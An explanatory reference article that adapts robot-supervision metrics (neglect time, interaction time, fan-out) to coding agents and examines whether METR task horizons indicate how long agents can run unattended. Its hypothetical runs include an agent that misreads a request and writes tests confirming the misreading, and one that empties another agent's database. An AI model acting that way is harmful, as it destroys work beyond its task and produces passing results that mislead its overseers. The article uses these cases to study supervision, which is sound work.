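# Estimating neglect tolerance and interaction time for language-model software agents

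## How robot researchers calculate the number of machines one person can supervise

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, works through a task by calling a software tool, for example to run a command or open a file, then reading the result and choosing its next action. Programmers now run several coding agents at once, which turns the time they used to spend waiting into active supervision, according to *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of interfaces for running agents in parallel. How many agents one person can supervise is therefore a practical question, and robotics researchers have studied a similar question about robots since the early 2000s.

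One person (the operator) directs several remote robots, for example to search a building. Each robot can work alone until it meets an obstacle, finishes its leg of the route or reaches a dead end, and then the operator has to give it new instructions. The operator can attend to only one robot at a time, so at some team size the robots will need help faster than one person can give it. Between 2003 and 2005, computer scientists at Brigham Young University developed a way to estimate that size from two measurements on a single robot, and later researchers still start from their formula.

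### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) begins with an imaginary robot in a field of trees and rocks. The robot accepts a compass heading, drives that way until it meets an obstacle, and then stops and waits. Its effectiveness at any moment is the speed at which it closes on a target. On a single leg, that speed stays level and then drops to zero. Because obstacles are at varying distances, the average over many legs is a smooth curve that slopes down over time. This curve describes the robot's neglect tolerance, or how its performance changes with the time since the operator last attended to it.

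To calculate neglect time (NT) from the curve, the researcher chooses a minimum acceptable level of performance. NT is how long the operator can leave the robot before its performance falls below that level. Denser obstacles shorten NT, but enlarging the field at the same obstacle density does not change it. NT therefore depends on both the robot and the kind of task, and a figure measured on easy ground will be too long for hard ground.

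Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must spend on the robot to bring it back to acceptable performance. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, set the bar higher in their formal definition, at peak performance. (The papers also differ over words. Olsen and Goodrich write NT for neglect tolerance, and Crandall and colleagues use "neglect tolerance" for the pair of NT and IT.)

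Together the two times give the share of the operator's attention that one robot takes up, which Olsen and Goodrich call robot attention demand:

RAD = IT / (IT + NT)

A car has a neglect time close to zero, so its RAD is close to 1 and the driver can do little else. The remaining fraction of the operator's time, 1 − RAD, is free for other robots.

Suppose now that every robot has a neglect time of 30 minutes and an interaction time of 6. The operator serves robot A from minute 0 to minute 6 and turns away. A will run acceptably until minute 36. Those 30 minutes have room for five more interactions of 6 minutes each: B until minute 12, C until 18, D until 24, E until 30 and F until 36. At that point A reaches its threshold just as the operator comes free, and the round starts again. Five other robots fit into A's neglect time, and A itself makes six. In general, the number of robots that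 one operator can keep working, the fan-out (FO), is

FO = NT / IT + 1

Attention demand (RAD) gives the same formula. Each robot in the example takes 6/36, or one sixth, of the operator's time, so the operator can supervise at most 1/RAD = (IT + NT)/IT = 6 robots. When the ratio is not a whole number, the operator has to round down. With an interaction time of 7 minutes, only four interactions fit into the 30 minutes of neglect time, and the team shrinks to five.

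Adding a seventh robot does not increase the average number at work, because six already take up all of the operator's time. With seven robots, the round lasts 42 minutes. Each robot runs well unattended for 30 of those minutes and spends 6 below the threshold, so an average of five are at work. With six robots, each runs well unattended for 30 minutes of a 36-minute round, which also gives an average of five.

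Fan-out depends only on the ratio of NT to IT. Doubling NT to an hour raises fan-out from six to eleven, and so does halving IT to 3 minutes. Olsen and Goodrich warn that designers cannot always change one quantity without changing the other. A robot that took its orders as statements in formal logic might run alone for a long time, but writing the orders might take so long that the operator ended up worse off. They also point out that a designer can lengthen NT by slowing the robot down, since a slow robot takes longer to hit a tree. That raises fan-out but may not get more of the job done, because fan-out counts the machines at work and not how much they do.

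### What fills the interaction time

Typing or steering is usually a small part of an interaction. Olsen and Goodrich divide what they call interaction effort into four parts:

- Subtask selection, or deciding which robot to serve next. An interface can rotate through the robots automatically, which costs the operator no effort but may leave the neediest robot until last. It can also rank them by apparent need, and then a robot with a broken wheel may keep coming up first when the best course is to abandon it.
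- Context acquisition, or working out what situation the chosen robot is in. Olsen and Goodrich think this is probably the largest contributor to an upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become.
- Planning, or deciding what the robot should do. This depends on the difficulty of the task and on how well the operator understands and trusts the robot, and very little on the number of robots.
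- Expression, or turning the plan into commands that the interface accepts.

Selection and context acquisition both take longer as the team grows, so fan-out affects interaction time as well as depending on it. The simple formula leaves out this effect, which soon showed up in experiments.

### Counting the robots that are actually at work

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), first tried to measure neglect time with no operator present. They put a simulated robot at a random spot, gave it a random goal, and timed it until it arrived or stopped making progress. These times were much longer than any they saw in actual use. Videotapes showed that operators redirected robots early when they saw dead ends coming, and set short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots to sort out small problems. The method also did not count the time a robot keeps working while the operator is attending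 to it.

Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with activity time (AT), which runs from an operator's command until the robot either stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the formula is

FO = AT / IT

and they relate the two times by AT = O × IT + NT, where O is the share of the interaction during which the robot is also active. For a car O is 1, because the car moves while the driver steers. For a factory robot O is 0, because it stands still during setup and then runs for days or months.

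Substituting one equation into the other gives FO = NT/IT + O, which shows that the "+ 1" in the earlier formula is the robot the operator is interacting with. That robot counts as working only if it keeps moving during the interaction. In the example with 30 and 6 minutes, the operator has six robots in rotation either way, but only five work at any one time if robots stop during the interaction.

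Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by giving each operator 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and averaging the number active at regular intervals. This avoided the many trials at every team size needed to find the point where adding robots stops improving the team's performance. Operators used the robots to search a maze for ten hidden targets. "Simple" robots drove straight at a goal and stopped at the first obstacle. "Bounce" robots worked their way around small obstacles but could not get out of dead ends, and "plan" robots detected everything within a certain radius and computed a path. Operators used the same interface for all three types, dragging a goal marker across a map.

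All three kinds of robot shared an interface so that the experiment could test whether interaction time depends on the interface. If it does, dividing activity time by fan-out should give roughly the same figure for each kind. Eight people each ran eight races at every obstacle density. They could win cash prizes, which were added after unmotivated volunteers had distorted the earlier trials.

| Obstacle density | Robot | Mean fan-out | Mean activity time | Computed interaction effort |
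|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| 35% | Bounce | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| 35% | Plan | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Simple | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Bounce | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| 22% | Plan | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

The differences between robot types in the last column are not statistically significant at either density. This is good evidence that fan-out grows in proportion to activity time. It is weaker evidence about interaction time, because nobody measured that directly. Most of an interaction happens in the operator's head, so Olsen and Wood inferred its length from fan-out and activity time and called the result a unitless "effort".

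Two further tests showed where the proportion does not hold. On a smaller screen, which forced operators to scroll, interaction effort rose by about a quarter for the bounce and plan robots and by 46% for the simple ones. Fan-out for the simple robots had fallen to 1.12, and operators were so busy with a single machine that they did little except enter commands. In the other test, Olsen and Wood made the bounce robots five times faster. Fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, as the formula predicts, but interaction effort also fell, from 3.51 to 2.51. They attribute the drop in interaction effort to monitoring and context switching, which take less effort when there are fewer robots to track.

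The task can also limit fan-out before the operator does, which Olsen and Goodrich call task saturation. When all the robots started in one corner of the maze, they crowded the edge of the unexplored area and fan-out was low, so Olsen and Wood spread them around the perimeter.

### Turning performance curves into a number

Olsen and Wood needed a whole fleet to measure fan-out. Crandall and colleagues wanted to predict it from experiments with individual robots, so they measured two curves. The neglect impact curve plots a robot's expected performance against the time since the operator turned away, and the interface efficiency curve plots it against the time since the operator returned. Performance often keeps falling for a few seconds after the operator returns, while they work out what the robot is doing, and then rises. Joined end to end, the curves form a sawtooth that rises while the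 operator attends to the robot and falls during neglect.

The measure of performance was how much closer the robot had come to its goal, divided by how much closer it could have come at top speed along the best route. This ratio ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when the robot moves away from its goal.

To sample the curves, the researchers used a secondary task to make people neglect a robot for a controlled length of time. The operator served a robot for as long as they liked and clicked a button when finished. The software then locked that robot for a randomly chosen period, between 10 and 60 seconds for the most autonomous type, and gave the operator either a second robot to serve or a series of two-digit sums. The sums occupied the operator's attention and short-term memory, so the operator returned to the robot without its situation fresh in mind, much as they would after helping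 another robot. Forty students took part in 120 ten-minute sessions.

The researchers tested three ways of controlling the robot: a joystick, instructions for the next intersection ("turn left"), and a string of waypoints on a map. *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2003) describes the same experiment in more detail. It reports that the joystick brought a robot up to speed within a few seconds, about ten seconds sooner than the other methods. But after 30 seconds of neglect, a robot with waypoints still worked at about 40% of capacity, while robots controlled by the other two methods were at or near zero.

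Researchers then use a performance threshold to convert each pair of curves into a neglect time and an interaction time. Crandall and Goodrich set the threshold at half of peak performance. In the 2005 paper, Crandall and colleagues adjusted it until the robot averaged about 30% of capacity over a full cycle. A stricter threshold keeps performance higher but brings the operator back sooner, which shortens neglect time and reduces the number of robots one person can supervise. A robot's neglect time therefore depends on the threshold chosen. Crandall and colleagues suggest that the threshold could also be a probability, such as 90% confidence that the robot will not fail.

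One experiment tested whether curves measured this way predict how a team will perform. Thirteen people supplied curves for two control schemes, and 24 others then ran teams of three robots in the same simulated mazes. Predicted and actual completion times agreed closely in the simpler mazes, though the data are not statistically significant. In complex mazes, the model predicted much worse performance than the teams achieved when most of their robots needed instructions at each intersection. Operators had reduced their workload by stationing robots in different regions and waiting for a goal to appear near one of them, which worked because any robot could collect any goal. Even so, the model ranked the possible teams in almost the right order.

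A smaller trial with a real robot in a condemned building gives more reason for caution in applying numbers from one setting to another. Waypoints had been the better scheme in simulation. In the building, the robot's estimate of its position was sometimes inaccurate, so waypoints on the map were sometimes misplaced, and turn-by-turn control reached higher performance. Its performance still decayed faster under neglect.

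Researchers still use the formula as a first guess at team size. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a mixed-reality display for drones that inspect buildings. Based on preliminary trials and the event rates in their simulation, the researchers estimated that each drone would need its operator about every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.81 seconds. Dividing 263 by 24.81 gives 10.6 drones. Six professional pilots then flew fleets of 5, 10 and 15, and kept track of the situation with up to about 10. The match is encouraging, but it is coarse because the study tested only three fleet sizes.

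### What the formula assumes

Crandall and colleagues present fan-out as an upper bound, and *Teams*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction, describes it as "only a designer guideline". Apart from taking the robots to be identical, the simple formula rests on these assumptions:

1. Neglect time and interaction time are constant. Every robot runs for the same 30 minutes and every interaction lasts the same 6, whatever the size of the team.
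2. No robot waits for attention. The operator reaches each one by the time its neglect time runs out; Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, cite later versions that add waiting times.
3. Switching between robots costs nothing. The operator loses no time in choosing the next robot or in recalling what it was doing, beyond what the measured interaction time already contains.
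4. The robots are independent. In Crandall and colleagues' definition, one robot cannot do another's job, and the performance of one does not depend on the performance of another.
5. The operator can see a failure or predict when it will come. Either a drop below the threshold is visible, or the operator knows the neglect time well enough to return before it happens.

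## What neglect means for an agent that works in software

When an operator neglected one of these robots, it slowed, stopped or drove away from its target, and a researcher could measure how much progress it lost. A coding agent has no physical position to measure. It reads files, edits them and runs commands, and this activity looks much the same whether or not it is leading to a correct solution. To draw a neglect curve for such an agent, a researcher first has to decide what to measure and when the neglect time ends.

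Robot researchers did not fully agree on what neglect tolerance means either. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020), a review, lists several definitions, including the time until performance falls below expectation, the idle period, and the time a machine operates without intervention. For a robot that drives acceptably until it hits a tree, the first and last of these are equal, so the choice between them hardly matters. A software agent can keep running long after its performance falls below expectation, so the same choice can change the answer from five minutes to three hours.

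### Three clocks

Three different times could pass for a software agent's neglect time:

- Human time is how long the task would take a skilled person. Task horizons are in this unit.
- Run length is the clock time from the operator's instruction until the agent stops, for whatever reason. Logs usually record this.
- Time to useful input is the clock time from the operator's last input until new input would improve the outcome. Logs do not record it, because it depends on what would have happened if the operator had stepped in.

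An operator deciding when to return to an agent needs to know how long it will be until their input is useful. Human time measures how long the job would take a person, but an agent may do two hours of that work in a few minutes. Run length shows when the agent stopped, which may be long after the operator should have returned.

### Four runs of one agent

Suppose an operator gives an agent four tasks on four different days. Each would take a skilled person two hours.

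On Monday the agent finishes correctly after 12 minutes and sits idle until the operator returns at minute 40. The operator could not have improved this result, but could have put the agent back to work from minute 12 by giving it a new task. Fan-out counts machines at work, so the neglect time is 12 minutes. Measuring only the gap between the operator's two inputs would give 40 minutes.

An agent may need a password 2 minutes into a task. If it stops and asks, its neglect time and run length are both 2 minutes, and the log shows a question. If a command hangs at the password prompt instead, the session may be logged as running until someone closes it, which would make the run length longer than the neglect time. If the agent can work on other parts of the task without the password, its neglect time is longer than 2 minutes, because it doesn't need a person until those parts are done.

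An operator asks an agent to "remove inactive users", meaning hide them from a list. At minute 5 the agent misreads this as a request to delete their accounts, and it spends the next three hours writing code, tests and documentation for that. The tests pass because they assume the same misreading. The neglect time is 5 minutes, when the agent made the mistake, but the observer records a completed task and a run of 185 minutes, 37 times as long.

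Suppose that at minute 8 an agent empties a test database another agent is using, and at minute 20 it finishes its own task correctly. Its neglect time is 20 minutes if we count only the task, but 8 minutes if we count everything the operator is responsible for. The observer sees no problem during the run, because any sign of trouble is in the other agent's log.

Human time is the same on all four days, while neglect time ranges from 2 to 12 minutes. Run length measures neglect time correctly on Monday and Tuesday, when the agent stopped as soon as it needed the operator, but not on Wednesday and Thursday, when it kept working past that point.

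An operator's help can lose its value quickly. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much a clarification helps at different points in a long run. Clarifying the goal helped only near the start. When that clarification came after 10% of the run, the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts fell from 0.78 to the baseline. Clarifying an input still helped somewhat until about halfway. After the midpoint, clarifications of any kind left agents worse off than never asking. If the same held for Wednesday's run, the operator would have had about 18 minutes to correct the misreading. An operator can also discard the run and start again, which loses the work so far but avoids having the agent patch a solution to the wrong problem.

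An agent's questions don't reliably show when input would help. In 300 unscripted sessions, Gulati and colleagues found that no frontier model asked within the best window. The models ranged from asking too often, in 52% of sessions, to never asking.

### The shape of the curve

In each of the four runs, the agent makes steady progress up to some moment, and then progress stops or reverses. The neglect curve for a single run is therefore a step, as it was for one leg of a robot's route, and only the average over many runs slopes. If an agent progresses at rate h while all is well, and a run ends or goes wrong at time T, the average performance t minutes after the operator leaves is

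h × P(T > t)

where P(T > t) is the share of runs that are still going well at time t. (This treats progress after T as zero, which is too kind to Wednesday's agent.)

Suppose ten runs on similar tasks end or go wrong after 2, 5, 8, 12, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 minutes. An operator who accepts half of full performance can stay away for 20 minutes, when the share of runs still going well drops below 50%. An operator who wants 90% can stay away for only 5 minutes. If each run performs fully until it ends or goes wrong, average performance falls only as runs drop out, so a performance threshold is equivalent to a threshold on the probability of failure.

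The height of the step, h, depends on the task. An agent that does two hours of human work in 12 minutes is working at ten times human speed, but it might only keep pace with a person on an unfamiliar codebase. Unlike a robot, a software agent has no top speed to measure its progress against, so a threshold makes sense only as a fraction of the agent's speed on that kind of task when all goes well.

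The curve can also drop below zero. Olsen and Goodrich noted that a robot driving into a dead end can look effective because it is quickly getting closer to its target, even though its progress is negative. The dead end eventually stops the robot, but an agent acting on a misreading may never meet anything that stops it.

Repairing a software agent's mistakes can take longer than the work it did. On the scale that Crandall and colleagues used, a robot could lose ground no faster than it could have gained it, but a software agent's losses have no such limit. Suppose Wednesday's operator needs 30 minutes to find and remove every change that rests on the misreading. The agent did five minutes of sound work and caused half an hour of repair, so the operator would have been better off if it had crashed at minute 5. One bad run can also cancel many good ones. If ten agents each finish a two-hour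 task, and one of them overwrites files that take a person 25 hours to restore, the repair takes longer than the 20 hours of work that all ten completed.

A robot that stops at a tree keeps the ground it has covered, but a software agent that crashes can lose progress and leave changes that need repair. According to *HiveMind* (2026), which describes a scheduler for concurrent agents, a coding agent typically cannot recover when a request to its language model fails mid-session. By then the agent has changed files, and restarting it loses the context it had built up.

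Sycara (2016) reports that robot swarms sometimes perform better when the operator delays input, an effect called neglect benevolence. A software agent might similarly do better if it is not interrupted while correcting its own mistake.

### How long the operator thinks the agent can run

An operator has to guess an agent's neglect time. Olsen and Wood saw operators step in well before their robots needed help. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) later built this into the model by splitting neglect time into how long a robot can operate without help and how long a person estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and how close the operator comes to that bound depends on the estimate.

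Underestimating or overestimating how long robots can run unattended leaves fewer of them at work. In the earlier example, six robots can each run for 30 minutes and then stand still during a 6-minute interaction. With perfect timing, the operator keeps five at work. An operator who believes the robots can run for only 12 minutes has time to serve just three, each working 12 minutes out of every 18, so an average of two are at work. An operator who believes they can run for an hour leaves each of the six idle for half of that hour. Each then works 30 minutes out of every 66, so fewer than three are at work on average.

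In a study comparing the new model with the two most common fan-out models, both older models predicted more robots than people managed to keep active, and the new model was more accurate. Actual fan-out fell further below the upper bound as the difference between a person's estimate of the robot's ability and its actual ability grew.

*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025), from the same group, shows how an experimenter can measure both times. It describes a simulated escape room in which a player sends robots across a map to collect keys and open locks before time runs out. While instructing a robot, the player estimates how long it will work alone. The player cannot watch all the robots continuously, so they see projected paths and countdown timers based on those estimates. The software calculates the true time from the robot's task and speed, and counts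 the active robots every second.

A second version of the game has walls, traffic and queues of commands, and players may interrupt a robot that is still working. When they do, the software adds the time the robot has already worked to the time it would have needed to finish its planned path. Interrupted runs of software agents need a similar correction, because their length measures only how long the operator was willing to wait. An agent has no planned path to measure, but a researcher could let a copy of the agent continue in an isolated environment and see when it stops or goes wrong.

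Later work supports the distinction. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed that the new model was more accurate in a different test domain with more uncertainty. Perkins's (2025) dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, draws on three experiments and concludes that team size depends on how well the robots' capability matches the person's "attentional strategy", and not on autonomy alone. All of this evidence comes from one line of research on robot teams, so it gives more support for applying the distinction to software agents than for applying any particular numbers.

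The operator's estimate matters more when a software agent won't send a notification before it does damage. On Monday and Tuesday the agent could have sent one when it finished or needed the password, so the operator would not have had to guess. (Some trials in the second escape room include such messages, for example that a robot has no task or has met a path error.) On Wednesday and Thursday no notification would have come until the damage was done, so the outcome depended on when the operator chose to look.

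Overestimating neglect tolerance also does more harm than it did in the game. A robot left too long in the simple escape room stands idle, while a software agent left too long may keep producing work that someone has to undo. An underestimate leads the operator to make unnecessary checks, but it is hard to judge from a log which checks were unnecessary. If an operator had checked Wednesday's agent at minute 6, the check would have seemed far too early for an agent that can run for 185 minutes, but it would actually have been a minute late.

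### A working definition

For software agents, the definition of neglect time used for robots must also cover failures that do not slow the agent down and count harm outside the agent's own task. The following working definition does both, but it is this reference's own and not an established one.

The neglect time of a software agent is the clock time from the operator's last input until the agent either stops for any reason or begins a step that would cause a loss above a chosen limit if nobody intervened.

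In symbols, NT = min(run length, time of the first step whose damage exceeds the limit). The damage from a step includes the work it wastes, the time needed to undo it, and the harm to anything else the operator is responsible for. The limit serves as the performance threshold. If the limit is ten minutes, a wrong turn that the agent notices and reverses within two minutes does not end the neglect time. Stopping always ends it, because the agent then does nothing until someone returns.

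The definition starts from what the agent does with the instruction it received, so the time to useful input is not zero just because better instructions at minute 0 would have improved Wednesday's outcome. The effort of writing a fuller instruction counts as interaction time. Interaction time and neglect time are still connected, as *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) stresses in its framework for supervising coding agents. The framework's seven stages are joined by loops because each stage affects how much supervision later ones need. An operator who saves a minute of typing by making a vague request may shorten the neglect time by much more than a minute.

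With a limit of ten minutes, the definition gives these results for the four runs:

| Run | Agent stops | First costly step | Neglect time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes correctly, then idles | 12 min | none | 12 min |
| Needs a password and asks for it | 2 min | none | 2 min |
| Misreads the request | 185 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Finishes, but damages other work | 20 min | 8 min | 8 min |

The results change with the limit, as they did for robots. Wednesday's misreading wastes three hours of the agent's time and half an hour of the operator's. If the operator tolerates a loss of four hours, the misreading no longer counts and the neglect time rises to 185 minutes. Thursday's figure of 8 minutes likewise holds only if restoring the database takes more than ten minutes.

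These are neglect times for single runs. The fan-out formula uses the average over many runs of the same kind, which is 21.7 minutes for the ten runs listed earlier. An operator deciding when to check on a run may prefer to use 5 minutes, when nine in ten runs are still on course.

The first column of times can come directly from a log. To fill in the second, someone who knows what the operator wanted has to review the run and find the step where it went wrong. Without this review, an estimate based on run lengths can only be an upper bound on neglect time.

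## Whether task horizons show how long an agent can be left alone

Reviewing every run for its first harmful step takes time, which a published figure could save if it could stand in for neglect time. The obvious candidate is the task horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in 2025, and its latest estimates for public models reach 27 hours. That figure measures how hard a task is, not how long an operator can leave the agent alone, and deriving a neglect time from it takes several assumptions.

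### How METR estimates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined the 50% horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task while METR times them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, not two and a half.
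2. The agent makes six independent runs at each task, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. A program scores each result as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The point where it crosses 80% gives the 80% horizon.

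The curve has two parameters. In the form used by Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, the chance of success on a task of human time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the same method to mathematical puzzles, calls the logistic curve a convenient form and not an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems.

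Some of the human times are experts' estimates, and the measured ones may be biased. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR paid its testers by the hour and added bonuses for succeeding and for beating everyone else's time, which pushes the estimates toward a lower bound. Leaving out failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter. But the testers came to each task without background, and someone who already knew the codebase would usually have been faster. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used until recently had no valid timed attempts, so METR used an expert's figure instead. Long tasks were the worst covered. When METR (2026) released that suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

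METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on that suite, and has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. On coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

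Models are also improving at work that is hard to score, but from a lower level. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure therefore applies to tasks with a checkable answer, and operators have no comparable figure for delegating a choice of research direction.

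### From a horizon to a neglect time

Someone who wants to turn the horizon into a neglect time has to assume roughly the following:

- Human time tracks difficulty for the agent, on the operator's own tasks as well as on METR's.
- The agent can be trusted with any task shorter than its horizon.
- Run length is human time divided by the agent's speed relative to a person.

If all of this held and an agent with a 27-hour horizon worked five times as fast as a person, an operator could leave it alone for 27/5 = 5.4 hours.

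METR states on its time horizon page that a horizon is not the length of time that an agent can act autonomously. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, makes the same point in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note that METR published in January 2026. He describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A more careful conversion from horizon to autonomous time might still work, depending on how well each assumption holds up.

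### Human time as a guide to difficulty

On METR's own tasks, the time a task takes a human predicts an agent's success well overall. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a model that gives each task its own difficulty and allows a curved relation between difficulty and human time. Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for agents. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

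The bend mostly changes the estimates for older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the straight and bent lines give almost the same curve, and the concern is with longer tasks instead. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect tasks longer than those in the suite to follow the same line. A flat or steep stretch among multi-day tasks would change what a 27-hour or 50-hour horizon means.

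The relation between task length and success can be much weaker outside METR's suite. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job, which should reflect the hours it takes, and a model's success on it.

The kind of task matters especially for neglect. METR's tasks are self-contained and state clearly what counts as success. They leave little room for mistakes like the misreading of "remove inactive users", so a horizon measured on them mostly doesn't reflect such mistakes. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Results from real work are consistent with this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard that the research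 group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolations from METR's data are more than thirty times the horizons OpenAI and Google see internally.

Even on METR's tasks, a model's horizon is uncertain by a large factor. Kwa gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR put at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The larger suite later narrowed this interval, which did not include errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried those errors through the calculation. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as one person usually differs from another, all horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere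 from 12 to 62 hours. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so METR's trend is much more certain than the single-model estimate an operator needs.

### Dividing by the agent's speed

The task horizon is measured in the time a person would take, so the operator has to know how fast the agent works to convert it into the agent's running time. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It does not publish exact times, because they vary with the company that serves the model and the software around it. Operators can measure the agent's speed in their own setup by comparing logged run times with estimates of how long each task would have taken a person.

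For a successful run that harms nothing else, dividing by speed gives the correct neglect time, which is the run length. For a failed run, METR's statement about speed does not apply, and the run length may be far longer than the neglect time anyway. METR's success data cannot correct for this because they include only whether the final result passed, so a run that went wrong in the first minute counts the same as one that failed at the last step.

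METR's runs also leave out the most common reason for an agent to stop, which is that it needs something from a person. As of Kwa's note, none of METR's tasks involved a back-and-forth with a person, so an agent could not stop to ask someone to clarify the request. At work, an agent with a 27-hour horizon may still have to stop after 2 minutes to ask for a password.

A run also cannot last longer than its task. If each job would take a person half an hour, an agent five times as fast finishes it in 6 minutes and then sits idle, whether its horizon is 3 hours or 27. A longer horizon increases neglect time only if the operator also delegates longer tasks. The operator can instead keep the agent busy for an hour by queuing ten unrelated half-hour jobs, but this does not require a longer horizon, since METR regards a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

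### How far below the horizon is safe

An agent fails half the time on tasks exactly at its 50% horizon. Kwa notes that when reliability is critical and the result is hard to check, a task is worth delegating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. The operator therefore needs to know how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed 90% or 99% of the time.

A simple answer comes from Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* As Zhao recounts, Ord observed that METR's original data fit a constant hazard well. A hazard is the rate at which runs fail among those that have not failed yet. If it is the same in every minute of human work, an agent's chances decay like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon H as the half-life:

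p(t) = 2^(−t/H)

To find the longest task with a success probability of at least q, solve for t:

t = H × log₂(1/q)

With a horizon of H = 27 hours, the agent has about a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour of human work. At that rate, it has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a human 8.7 hours, a 90% chance at 4.1 hours and a 99% chance at 0.4 hours. So an operator who wants nine tasks in ten to succeed should delegate tasks less than a sixth as long as the horizon.

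If the agent works five times as fast as a person, a task of 4.1 human hours (the 90% figure) takes it 49 minutes. Nine runs in ten last the full 49 minutes and one goes wrong before the end, so the average neglect time is about 47 minutes if each failure does harm from the moment it begins. A 27-hour task would take the agent 5 hours 24 minutes, but the average neglect time would be only 3 hours 54 minutes because half the runs go wrong before the end.

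These figures depend heavily on the formula. METR's logistic curve produces different figures from the same 27 hours, and they vary with the curve's steepness, β. The table below compares the constant hazard with two logistic curves, using values of β that Zhao estimated for two models on METR's earlier suite.

| Chance of success | Constant hazard | Logistic, β = 1 (about that of Gemini 3 Pro) | Logistic, β = 0.67 (GPT-5.2) |
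|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 h | 27 h | 27 h |
| 80% | 8.7 h | 6.8 h | 3.4 h |
| 90% | 4.1 h | 3.0 h | 1.0 h |
| 99% | 23 min | 16 min | 1.6 min |

At 90%, the longest acceptable task ranges from one to four hours of human work. An agent working at five times human speed would finish it in 12 to 49 minutes.

More data at the 50% success level would not show which column is right. Kwa explains that METR's curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. According to Zhao, Moss (2026) allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and this changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. The bottom row of the table is pure extrapolation. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of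 the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

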